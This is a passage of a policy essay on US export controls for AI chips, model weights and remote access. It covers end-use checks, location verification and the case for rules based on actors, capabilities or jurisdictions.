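# When End Use Cannot Be Verified: Should AI Rules Target Actors, Capabilities or Jurisdictions?

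## How a restriction on technology is put together

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Those affecting artificial intelligence mostly cover dual-use items, which have civilian uses but can also serve an army, a terrorist group, a weapons programme or a police force. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) takes its definition of dual-use items from a US statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the act, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the dual-use rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department handles weapons exports, and the Treasury handles financial sanctions.

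A government that restricts AI chips is worried about end use, meaning what the recipient does with the item, but it can rarely check this. A bank and a missile laboratory can order the same server, and it looks the same in both buildings. An AI company that sells access to a model has a similar problem with its customers. Both therefore write rules about things they can observe: who the recipient is, how powerful the item is, and where the recipient is based.

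### Four questions about a transaction

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, the part of the regulations that tells an exporter where to begin, puts the facts that matter as plain questions. What is it? Where is it going? Who will receive it? What will they do with it? (There is a fifth, "What else do they do?", which is aimed at people who finance a weapons project or forward its freight. An ordinary sale turns on the other four.)

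The Commerce Control List classifies items. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a technical description and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. An item that falls under the regulations but matches no entry gets the label EAR99, as most ordinary goods do.

The exporter checks the destination on the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons for control. An X in the cell for that country and the item's reason for control means that the shipment needs a licence. The regulations also sort countries into groups. AI rules often refer to group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. They usually also list Macau by name.

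Lists of parties restrict who can receive exports. They name people who have lost their export privileges and organisations to which shipments need a licence, such as those on the Entity List. Each end-use rule in part 744 of the regulations forbids unlicensed exports for a particular purpose, such as building missiles.

The control list and the chart together determine whether an item needs a licence, so a listed item bound for a friendly country may not need one. The party and end-use rules generally apply to everything under the regulations, including EAR99 goods, which are not on the control list.

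A licence requirement means that exporters must apply for permission, and how much it restricts exports depends on the policy officials use to review applications. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 kept the licence requirement for exporting Nvidia's H200 chip to China but changed the review policy from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The exporter must certify, among other things, that US supply is sufficient and that the recipient has adequate security procedures. A licence exception is more permissive because it allows any shipment that meets its conditions without a separate application.

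### One order for servers

Suppose that in December 2026 a data-centre operator in Osaka orders several thousand servers from a US supplier, each full of top-end AI chips.

The supplier first classifies the item. Chips of this class fall under ECCN 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090, both of which are based on measured performance, so the items ordered are on the control list.

The next element is the destination. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion in these countries, meaning that someone passes the item on to a forbidden user or place. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also restored older requirements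 for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Japan is not among the five countries or in any of these groups, so it does not trigger a licence requirement as a destination.

The supplier then checks the operator receiving the chips against the party lists and finds out who owns it. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), advanced chips need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the buyer is located elsewhere. A sale to the Osaka subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company would therefore need a licence. In this example, the operator is Japanese-owned and on no list.

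That leaves the use, which the operator says will be renting out the computing power. Under the November rule, the supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there. Morrison Foerster gives the limit for a significant amount as 12 million units of total processing performance, the US measure of chip power, added up across linked data centres. The rule continues to apply to the servers, so if the operator takes on such customers two years later and crosses the limit, it needs a licence then.

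This is an odd end-use rule. BIS says it fears that someone will train AI models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage or disinformation. (The rule's text uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", for AI because an executive order prescribes it.) But the supplier has to find out where the data centre's customers have their headquarters and how much computing power they get, not whether any of them plans such a thing. Only an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software behind shopping sites and social media feeds, depends on what the customers compute.

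### Catch-all controls and the meaning of "knowledge"

A catch-all control is an end-use rule that covers unlisted items. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the US versions to the early 1990s, when the government wanted to cover goods that were too widely available to list but still useful for making missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An industrial pump, for example, may need no licence for most buyers, but it needs one if the exporter knows it will go into a nerve-agent plant. The same kind of rule already applies to AI models of US origin.

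A great deal then depends on the meaning of "knows". BIS defines knowledge to include, besides positive knowledge, "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. Officials may infer that awareness from an exporter's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. The definition gives no percentage. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not". On a plain reading, that would have lowered the threshold, but the definition in force in August 2026 still uses "high probability".

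Exporters can be penalized based on what they had reason to know, as well as what they actually knew. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a $140 million resolution in July 2025 with an exporter of chip-design software over sales to China. The exporter pleaded guilty in the criminal case, while the BIS settlement rested on what the company had reason to know, including circumstances it was aware were highly probable. The article interprets this as an escalation because the case no longer rested on actual knowledge alone.

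The standard is also less demanding than it sounds. BIS's guidance tells exporters to look for "red flags", such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer who offers cash for very expensive equipment, or a freight forwarder named as the final destination. Once a flag appears, the exporter must inquire, and it may not protect itself by telling its sales staff to avoid the subject. Without a flag, it has no duty to "go behind" what the customer says unless a specific rule demands more. In the ordinary case, then, the exporter may rely on the customer's account of the end use, and a customer who lies raises no flag if its business and order are plausible. BIS now expects more for advanced chips, and the November 2026 rule calls for robust due diligence by data centres, foundries and chip exporters. The rule singles out information on whether persons in D:5 or Macau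 directly or indirectly own the customer, which is again a matter of identity and location.

BIS can also decide for the exporter that a specific transaction needs a licence, and tell the company so in an is-informed letter. For example, under *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, the rule on military customers in China, Russia and five other countries, BIS may do this when it sees an "unacceptable risk" of military use or diversion. It may notify a company individually or publish a notice to everyone, and it must confirm any oral notice in writing within two working days. According to BIS's introduction to the end-use rules, a shipment already in transit must stop until the exporter has a licence.

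From then on, the exporter's own beliefs about the customer no longer matter. In an example from CSET, a foreign company plans to send a US-origin AI model to another firm abroad, and BIS suspects that the model could help develop a missile. BIS could inform the company that this otherwise uncontrolled transfer needs a licence, and would then probably refuse the licence. The letter is useful to a government that is unsure how a technology will be used, because it requires only a risk and no new regulation. Exporters that receive no letter are still responsible for what they know.

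The European Union has a similar catch-all in Article 4 of its 2021 dual-use regulation. Unlisted items need an authorisation if a national authority informs the exporter that they may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported arms. An exporter who is "aware" of such a purpose must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation. Member states may extend this duty to exporters who have grounds for suspicion. The EU rule's aims are narrower than the American ones have become. Wolf (2024), who ran US dual-use export policy under President Obama, said in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that allied countries' laws are largely limited to "classical" controls, those on weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms and the items that go into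 them. If he is right, European governments have less legal authority for a rule like the American one of November 2026.

### Three stand-ins for end use

Wolf also says the present system dates from a time when it was easier to tell civil items and users from military ones. One can infer a good deal about the purpose of a specialised missile part from the part itself, but very little about the purpose of a general-purpose AI chip from the chip.

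When nobody can establish how a technology will be used, a rule-maker can still try to prevent harm by targeting actors, capabilities or jurisdictions. A rule about actors restricts named or vetted recipients. A rule about capabilities restricts technology that exceeds some level of performance. A rule about jurisdictions restricts by place, which may be the destination, the user's location or nationality, or where the parent company is based. Each relies on an observable fact as a proxy for use, so it can restrict harmless users (over-inclusion) or miss harmful ones (under-inclusion).

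An AI company's terms of service and access rules typically ask the same questions in private form.

| Question | US export law | AI company | Design, when use is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will receive it? | Denial orders, Entity List | Identity checks, account bans, schemes for vetted users | Actors |
| What is it? | Commerce Control List | Which models and features an account can reach | Capabilities |
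| Where is it going? | Country Chart, country groups | List of supported countries | Jurisdictions |
| What will they do with it? | End-use rules, catch-all controls | Usage policy | The other three stand in |

Real rules can mix the categories in the table. The US definition of a "military end user" covers armies, national police and intelligence services, as well as any entity whose functions are meant to support military end uses. To tell whether a private firm in China meets this definition, an exporter has to know what the firm does, so a rule about users still depends on use. BIS publishes a list of such firms, but says that the list is incomplete and that exporters must themselves assess unlisted firms in the countries the rule covers.

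### Chips, weights and access

It also matters whether a rule withholds chips, model weights or access to a running model. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and stop at a port, but the seller has little control over them once they have shipped. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can run, modify and copy the model, and the developer cannot take it back. A user with access to a running model sends requests over a network to someone else's machines and gets answers. The provider keeps the weights, sees the requests if its privacy terms allow it, and can refuse further requests.

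The standing US regulations deal mainly with chips, though the government has also restricted models, as in the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave model weights their own control-list entry, ECCN 4E091, but the government never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule deleted the entry. The catch-all controls still apply to weights that a developer keeps private. Publicly available software and technology mostly fall outside the regulations, including the many models whose weights anyone can download. A US citizen or company still may not use such a model to help someone build a biological weapon because, as CSET points out, that prohibition applies to the person's conduct regardless of where the software came from.

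Access fits the regulations worst. They govern "items", which BIS defines as commodities, software and technology, but a customer who types questions into a hosted model receives neither the chips nor the weights. The same gap exists for customers who rent chips in a foreign data centre to train their own models. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as bringing remote access to chips into line with the controls on physical shipment. The rule applies to the hardware, which may need a licence because of who will later log in to it.

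## What can and cannot be checked about the use of AI

Rules based on recipient, performance or location make sense only if end use itself is hard to check. Exporters and officials carry out checks before and after a sale, and some work fairly well. Most of these checks show who bought the chips or where the chips are, but hardly any show what the chips compute.

### Checks before a sale

The easiest check is to have the customer state in writing what the chips are for, such as cloud services or data analysis, and promise not to use them for weapons, though this gives the exporter only the information the customer chooses to provide.

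An exporter can also compare the statement with the customer's business. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, include this among ten checks they think the United States could put in place within about a year. An auditor checks business registers, annual reports and financial statements to see whether the order fits the customer's business. A biology laboratory that wanted an unusually large amount of computing power would stand out. The comparison is cheap and needs no access to the customer's premises, although company records are hard to get in some countries. It fails against a buyer that sets up or acquires a front company whose business would explain the order. It also fails in the more ordinary case of a genuine cloud company with a customer that trains models for an army.

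Customer screening checks who the buyer is. The exporter or an auditor collects the names of the buyer's parent companies, directors and large shareholders, and compares them with the Entity List and the sanctions lists. Commercial software can search corporate filings for links the buyer has not mentioned, but its results are only as reliable as its data. Avellar and Grunewald point out that screening works before export but cannot serve as monitoring afterwards.

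The company that made the chips often never deals with the final user. Nvidia sells some chips directly, while others pass through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. The reseller is liable under US law, but US officials may need a foreign government's help to see its records. Auditors could trace a random sample of chips through invoices, bills of lading and warehouse logs. Avellar and Grunewald would use these audits mainly to confirm that US companies are not selling directly to forbidden customers, because documents can be forged and the full chain is too long to follow.

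### Visits after delivery

BIS can also check exported goods in person. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), specialists pick out risky shipments from shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports. An export control officer then visits the user to see whether the goods are there and in use as intended. A specialist proposes one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the user is complying, and "unfavorable" means something is wrong, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the user refused entry or could not be found.

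In fiscal year 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 54 before shipment and 1,786 after, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. These figures cover everything under the dual-use rules, not just AI chips. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, and many exports need no licence. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,620. The year before, they made over 1,400 in 60 countries, according to the findings of a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki.

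Few people do this work. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025. If those 12 did all 1,620 checks, each did about 135 in the year, or one every two working days. In July 2026, BIS head Kessler (2026) told Congress that 25 enforcement officials were stationed abroad and asked for money to raise this to 65. The request would increase the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

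BIS makes very few visits in China, even though the country gets a large share of its attention. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 of about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after shipment, about one in 14,600. That ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, because the total includes ordinary goods and specialists choose what to check by risk. BIS's handling of the selected cases is harder to excuse. The inspectors general found that 99 of the 642 were still open in BIS's tracking system, and in 23 of these nobody had carried out the check. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, BIS had failed to put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on its watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the inspectors general, whose recommendations BIS accepted.

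A completed visit is good evidence of where chips are. The inspector compares the serial numbers of a sample of chips with the numbers on file and counts the racks. But the check depends on records, and BIS's general recordkeeping rules do not require owners to keep inventory logs. An inspector may therefore know how many chips a company has received over the years but not how many should be in the room.

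An indictment from March 2026 illustrates how inspectors could be deceived during a site visit. Prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the charges, the scheme involved putting non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of the missing servers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should verify who is showing them around and test whether the equipment runs. Video inspections would cost less, but they are easier to stage, and a company could now show the inspector synthetic footage of a compliant facility.

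Visits also tend to confirm what the owner has declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because its early inspections concentrated on individual facilities.

### What an inspector sees in a data centre

After the Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. The cameras were useful because a forbidden engine test is recognizable on sight. The use of a machine tool is harder to identify, since the same lathe can cut parts for a car or a missile, but an experienced visitor can learn something about it from the finished parts, the fixtures that hold them and the metal in the storeroom.

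A camera in a data centre shows only servers, which look the same whether they are ranking advertisements or training a model to recognise military targets. An inspector with access to the software learns what is running at that moment, but the operator can start a different job minutes after the inspector leaves, without moving any equipment.

Remote access also makes end use hard to check, because the person whose purpose matters is not where the chips are. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) mentions Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore that is suspected of selling such access to Chinese companies. An inspector could visit such a data centre and find every chip in its approved place and held by its approved owner.

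The cloud provider is in a better position than the inspector, since it keeps records of who rented which machines and for how long. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of these records. For each customer, the provider would calculate

computing used = peak speed of a chip × share of that speed in use × seconds × number of chips.

The result is a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. A customer who rents 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of capacity for 30 days would use about 10^24 FLOP. Providers that cannot measure that percentage could estimate it from billing records or power consumption. Providers would report the totals to BIS or an auditor twice a year.

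No such audit regime exists yet, and a customer could evade one by splitting its work among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They would combine the audits with identity rules, under which large customers would declare their business and intended workloads and an auditor would compare the declaration with public records. The due-diligence duties in the November 2026 rule already cover part of this.

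All this can establish who rented the computing and how much they used. Two existing US rules also depend on its purpose, which is harder to establish. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, but an invoice for 10^24 FLOP looks the same whether the customer trained a recommender or a language model, so the provider has to believe the customer or look inside the job. Under a policy statement from May 2025, US persons may need a licence to help train an AI model if they know that it will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for certain foreign companies. A provider that only counts operations will rarely know this.

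The amount of computing used is also a poor guide to danger when that amount is small. Avellar and Grunewald concede that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models, needed less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

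### Locating a chip by its response time

Location verification is the closest to deployment of the proposals for better checks. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends a short message from a known place to the chip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves that this particular chip answered. The landmark measures how long the exchange took.

The method relies on the speed of light. A signal covers at most about 300 km in a millisecond, and it has to travel both ways, so a reply after *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 150 × *t* km of the landmark. Guangzhou is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore, and longer over real cables. A reply after 5 milliseconds therefore rules out Guangzhou, but a reply after 40 milliseconds could come from a chip there or from one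 near the landmark on a slow connection.

Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* puts the accuracy of chip location checks at tens to hundreds of miles. This is precise enough to tell most countries apart but too coarse to reveal anything private. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the network of landmarks. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for its newer Blackwell chips.

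A cheater can easily delay a reply, but this only makes the chip's location less certain. Making a distant chip look near is harder. The cheater could take over a landmark or lease a private fibre line that is faster than the system assumes. No signal can travel faster than light, but a system that allows for ordinary internet delays will draw smaller circles than the speed of light alone would justify. As remedies, Avellar and Grunewald propose a dense network of landmarks near risky countries and a register of where each chip should be.

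The simplest evasion is to disconnect the chip from the network. Burga argues that this would alert BIS because the chip would stop confirming its location. That works only if someone keeps a list of the chips that should be reporting and follows up on those that stop, and BIS's record with its own open cases is not encouraging. The method also cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. Burga himself would not rely on it, or on any other on-chip mechanism, to make sales to China or Russia safe.

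Avellar and Grunewald also propose a much cruder test that needs no new technology. BIS would pick a chip at random by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips are in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia processors), so occasional requests should not disrupt them much. BIS would need a register of chips, and the embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

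Companies have begun to act without waiting for a law. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced wider export-control programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require "neocloud" customers outside the United States (specialist firms that rent out AI chips) to adopt software that can track processors for US government audits.

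### Looking inside the workload

Checking use directly would mean classifying workloads, that is, using a job's code, data or behaviour to work out what kind of job it is. Methods for doing this are still mostly at the research stage. Scher lists 28 ways to verify a hypothetical international ban on certain AI research, including reviewing training runs and training data, monitoring chips for forbidden experiments, and restricting chips to approved models. He concedes that some are not ready to implement and that others may prove undesirable. AI companies already do something related when they monitor the queries that users send to finished models.

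One of Scher's proposals is to have an AI system read all the code at a high-risk organisation and report only violations to inspectors. He says it would be difficult for inspectors to be sure that the organisation submits all the relevant code every time and that nobody has tricked the reviewing system. His scheme also assumes governments that have agreed to be inspected, but a company that has lied to get its chips will not volunteer its code.

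Hardware-enabled guarantees would build checks on AI use into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor", a small extra chip that sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would allow others to verify claims about what the AI chip has done, and it could enforce rules about what the AI chip may do in future. In principle, a government could then confirm that a data centre had stayed within certain rules without seeing the centre's data.

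Governments that distrust each other would first need to agree on a design, watch over its production and keep a register of chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that existing commercial security modules would often be too weak, because their makers designed them for lower stakes and rushed them to market. They expect a basic version could spread fairly quickly, but strong assurance would take time. Burga likewise writes that location checks can use functions already on the chips, while other on-chip mechanisms, such as metering use or requiring a renewable licence for the chip to keep working, may need years of research.

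Suppose someone slips 1,000 doctored devices into production under such a system, and inspectors thoroughly test one in every thousand finished devices. The chance that they test at least one doctored device is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With ten doctored devices, it falls to about 1%. Inspectors would therefore have a fair chance of catching someone who needs many compromised chips to train a large model, but would probably miss someone who needs only a few. Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system, and they accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would escape it.

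### The two bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of location check. It was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require advanced chips abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable".

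The bill lets the department choose the mechanism. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip. These differ greatly in strength, and an attestation is just one more statement by the company under scrutiny. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that the audits in the bill are "periodic" rather than random, which would give an owner time to prepare. The replica servers in the Super Micro case suggest this is a serious weakness.

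In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Still, the working H100 prototype and Nvidia's development work fit Foster's account better than the association's.

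In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described Scott's approval as the last one the package needed and expected the text within days. As of 4 December, the Act was close to passage but not yet law.

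The Remote Access Security Act, which was before Congress in mid-2026, would address rented computing by giving BIS explicit power to regulate remote access to advanced chips where national security or foreign policy is at risk, instead of working through conditions on the hardware. It is not one of the three measures in the defence package. However, Faisal reports that one of those three, the AI Overwatch Act, contains language on Chinese firms' remote use of overseas chips, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, who also introduced the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act. Either text would settle a question of legal authority, but a provider would still have to find out what its customers are doing.

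### Identity, location and quantity, but not purpose

Avellar and Grunewald rate how reliably each of their checks would detect a violation, based on their own judgement rather than tests. The table lists most of these ratings next to what each check can establish.

| Check | Fact it can establish | Effectiveness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | Identity | Medium | In use |
| Tracing shipping documents | Location | Low | Adapts existing practice |
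| Visits | Location and quantity | High | In use |
| Video inspections | Location and quantity | Medium | Adapts existing practice |
| Short-notice return of a chip | Location | High | New |
| Response-time measurement | Location | High | New |
| Audits of rented computing | Quantity | Medium | New |
| Comparison with line of business | Whether the declared use is plausible | Low | Adapts existing practice |

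Only checks on location are rated high. Avellar and Grunewald classify the last two rows as "end-use verification", but one check counts operations and the other compares a statement with a company profile. Both authors consider chip controls indispensable, so they have no obvious motive to underrate the means of enforcing them. They also admit that most of their checks rely to some degree on material from the exporter or owner, who could falsify it.

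Better technology would make more uses of AI checkable, but not all of them. A guarantee processor might one day prove that a chip ran a certain program on a certain dataset. But a model trained on protein data can help design a medicine or a toxin, and an intelligence agency can later adopt a translation model that a civilian firm trained in good faith. In both cases, the same computation can serve different uses, depending on what people intend or do afterwards.

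Investigators learn about intentions mainly from people and documents. Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to uncover secret projects, and also includes interviews, search warrants and ordinary intelligence work. Investigators can use these methods to learn a suspected buyer's purpose, but an exporter with thousands of orders has neither the powers nor the time to use them.

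## How doubt about use turns into a rule about categories

An exporter or licensing officer who cannot find out what a particular buyer will do still has to approve or refuse the sale, and can only go by how often buyers of that kind misuse the item. If the feared harm is large, even a low rate of misuse can justify refusing the whole group, which creates a rule about the group. The arithmetic below, an original illustration with invented numbers, shows when such a refusal becomes justified. It does not describe how BIS or any company decides.

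### How small a risk justifies refusal

Suppose that a fraction *p* of buyers will misuse the item and the seller cannot tell which ones. A sale to an honest buyer brings a benefit *B*, and a sale to a misuser causes a harm *L*. Both are totals for society, so *L* includes damage that the seller never pays for. The expected value of a sale is

(1 − p) × B − p × L,

which is negative when

p > B / (B + L).

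If a sale to a misuser does as much harm as an honest sale does good, selling is worthwhile only while misusers make up less than 50% of buyers. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, that limit falls to 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose that, at this second ratio, 2% of 1,000 buyers are misusers. If B is the benefit of one honest sale, the 980 honest sales produce 980B of benefit and the other 20 do 2,000B of harm. It is therefore better to refuse all 1,000 buyers than to sell to them all, even though 98% of them would have done no harm.

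This limit is far below the "high probability" at which the catch-all controls bind an exporter. An exporter who sees a 5% chance that a buyer will divert the goods may therefore still ship, even though, with L at 100B, the sale's expected net cost is about four times the benefit of an honest sale. The exporter earns the price and bears little of the harm, so it has no commercial reason to be stricter than the law. A government that worries about low probabilities of great harm therefore needs a rule that does not depend on suspicion of the individual buyer.

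The seller could check the buyers instead, but a check that misses too many misusers costs money without changing the decision. Suppose a check catches half the misusers and wrongly flags 10% of the honest buyers. Of the 1,000 buyers, 10 misusers and 882 honest ones pass. Misusers make up 1.1% of those who pass, which is still above the limit, so the seller should refuse them as well. With the same rate of false alarms, the check would have to catch about 56% of the misusers to make selling to those who pass worthwhile, or about 83% if 5% of the buyers were misusers.

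A check can thus be informative without changing the decision. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on AI chips "low", "medium" or "high", but these ratings alone are not enough to determine which checks would change a decision, because that also depends on how much harm misuse would do and how common it is.

### A list, a ban and a slower chip

Two rules can be compared on the same 1,000 applicants. The first is a list of named firms, which stops 8 of the 20 misusers and refuses 2 honest buyers by mistake. The second is a ban on one country, which stops 18 misusers and refuses 300 honest buyers. Each rule costs the harm done by the misusers it misses plus the benefit of the honest sales it blocks:

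list: 12L + 2B

ban: 2L + 300B

The ban stops 10 more misusers than the list, but it also blocks 298 more honest sales. The ban is therefore the better rule only if the harm from one misuser (L) is more than about 30 times the benefit of one honest sale (B).

| Rule | Cost if L = 10B | Cost if L = 100B | Cost if L = 400B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to everyone | 200B | 2,000B | 8,000B |
| List | 122B | 1,202B | 4,802B |
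| Country ban | 320B | 500B | 1,100B |
| Refuse everyone | 980B | 980B | 980B |

At L = 10B, the ban is worse than having no rule. At L = 100B, the list is much better than selling to everyone but worse than refusing everyone, because 12 of the 990 buyers it still allows (1.2%) are misusers. Above roughly 340B, even the ban lets through too much misuse. So two officials who agree on every fact about the buyers can support opposite rules if they disagree about how bad misuse would be. Much of the argument over AI exports probably has this form, since estimates of the harm range from a somewhat better-equipped rival to mass casualties.

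Lists and bans both rely on estimates of *p*. Eight of the ten firms on the list are misusers, or 80%. In the banned country, 18 of 318 firms are misusers, or 5.7%, compared with 2 of 682 elsewhere, or 0.3%. The list is much more accurate about the firms it names, but at L = 100B the listed firms and the firms in the banned country are both above the 1% limit, and the ban covers far more of the misusers.

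A capability threshold reduces *L* without changing *p*. Suppose the seller offers everyone a slower chip that gives an honest buyer 70% of the original benefit and lets a misuser do only 10B of harm. The limit on *p* rises from 1% to 6.5%. Selling the slower chip to all 1,000 applicants produces 686B of benefit and 200B of harm, a net gain of 486B, about the same as the 480B from selling the full chip under the country ban. Nobody has to judge any buyer or country. The calculation assumes that a misuser cannot make up for slower chips by buying more of them.

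### Why lawmakers accept errors they can foresee

Legal theorists studied this kind of trade-off long before anyone exported AI chips. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation that officials follow even where it fails to serve the justification behind it. For example, a minimum driving age of sixteen is a rough way to ensure that only responsible people drive. It is over-inclusive because it bars some fifteen-year-olds who would drive well, and under-inclusive because it allows some forty-year-olds who drive badly. An official who could set the age aside for any careful fifteen-year-old would be using it as a rule of thumb, which Schauer contrasts with a true rule.

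He defends true rules because officials also make mistakes when they judge cases one by one. He prefers a procedure with six expected errors in a thousand to one with ten, even if the six are foreseeable and an official could have corrected each one. In a footnote he weights errors by "the product of frequency and harm", as the table above does. He says that whether the comparison favours the rule depends on who would otherwise decide.

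Without a rule about categories, export decisions would fall to sales staff who stand to earn a commission and licensing officers with a customer's letter in front of them. The Harvard Gazette's *Schauer* (2003), an article on his later book about profiling, quotes him as saying that generalisation "disempowers individual discretion when discretion is not to be trusted". A performance limit or a country group takes the decision away from both groups. Schauer would call this an allocation of power, because whoever may set the rule aside for a good reason in fact holds the authority to decide. Many US licensing policies fall between his two types. Under a presumption of denial, an applicant can still get a licence, but only with a strong reason. The change to case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 therefore gave some of that power back to licensing officers.

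Cost is another reason to use a rule. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines a rule as a law whose content lawmakers settle before people act, and a standard as one whose content a court or agency settles afterwards. A rule usually costs more to write than a standard, but less for people to interpret and officials to apply. The duty not to ship with "knowledge" of a forbidden use is close to a standard, because the exporter has to guess what BIS will later say it should have noticed. A country group is a rule that anyone can look up. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can cheaply work out what it requires.

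Rules have an advantage over standards when a product is sold thousands of times to similar customers, because BIS can estimate the group's risk once and exporters need not repeat the work for every order. Standards also depend more on penalties after the event, and a fine does not bring back a shipment of chips or erase a copied model.

Kaplow separates the choice between a rule and a standard from the question of how detailed a law should be. Lawmakers choose how crude a rule is, and they can refine it without turning it into a standard. Suppose that 151 of the 318 applicants in the banned country are hospitals and retailers, and only one of them is a misuser. Their misuse rate is 0.7%, below the limit, so exempting them would bring 150B in benefit and 100B in harm. The exemption for commercial recommender systems in the November 2026 chip rule follows this reasoning. Such an exemption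 is worthwhile only as long as misusers do not start calling themselves retailers, because in this example a second misuser would raise the harm to 200B, more than the benefit.

### Technologies whose uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask when states can agree to limit a technology that has both military and civilian uses. They rate each technology on two properties. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one, judging by the technology's physical appearance, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. The second, integration, is how widespread its use is in the armed forces and the economy.

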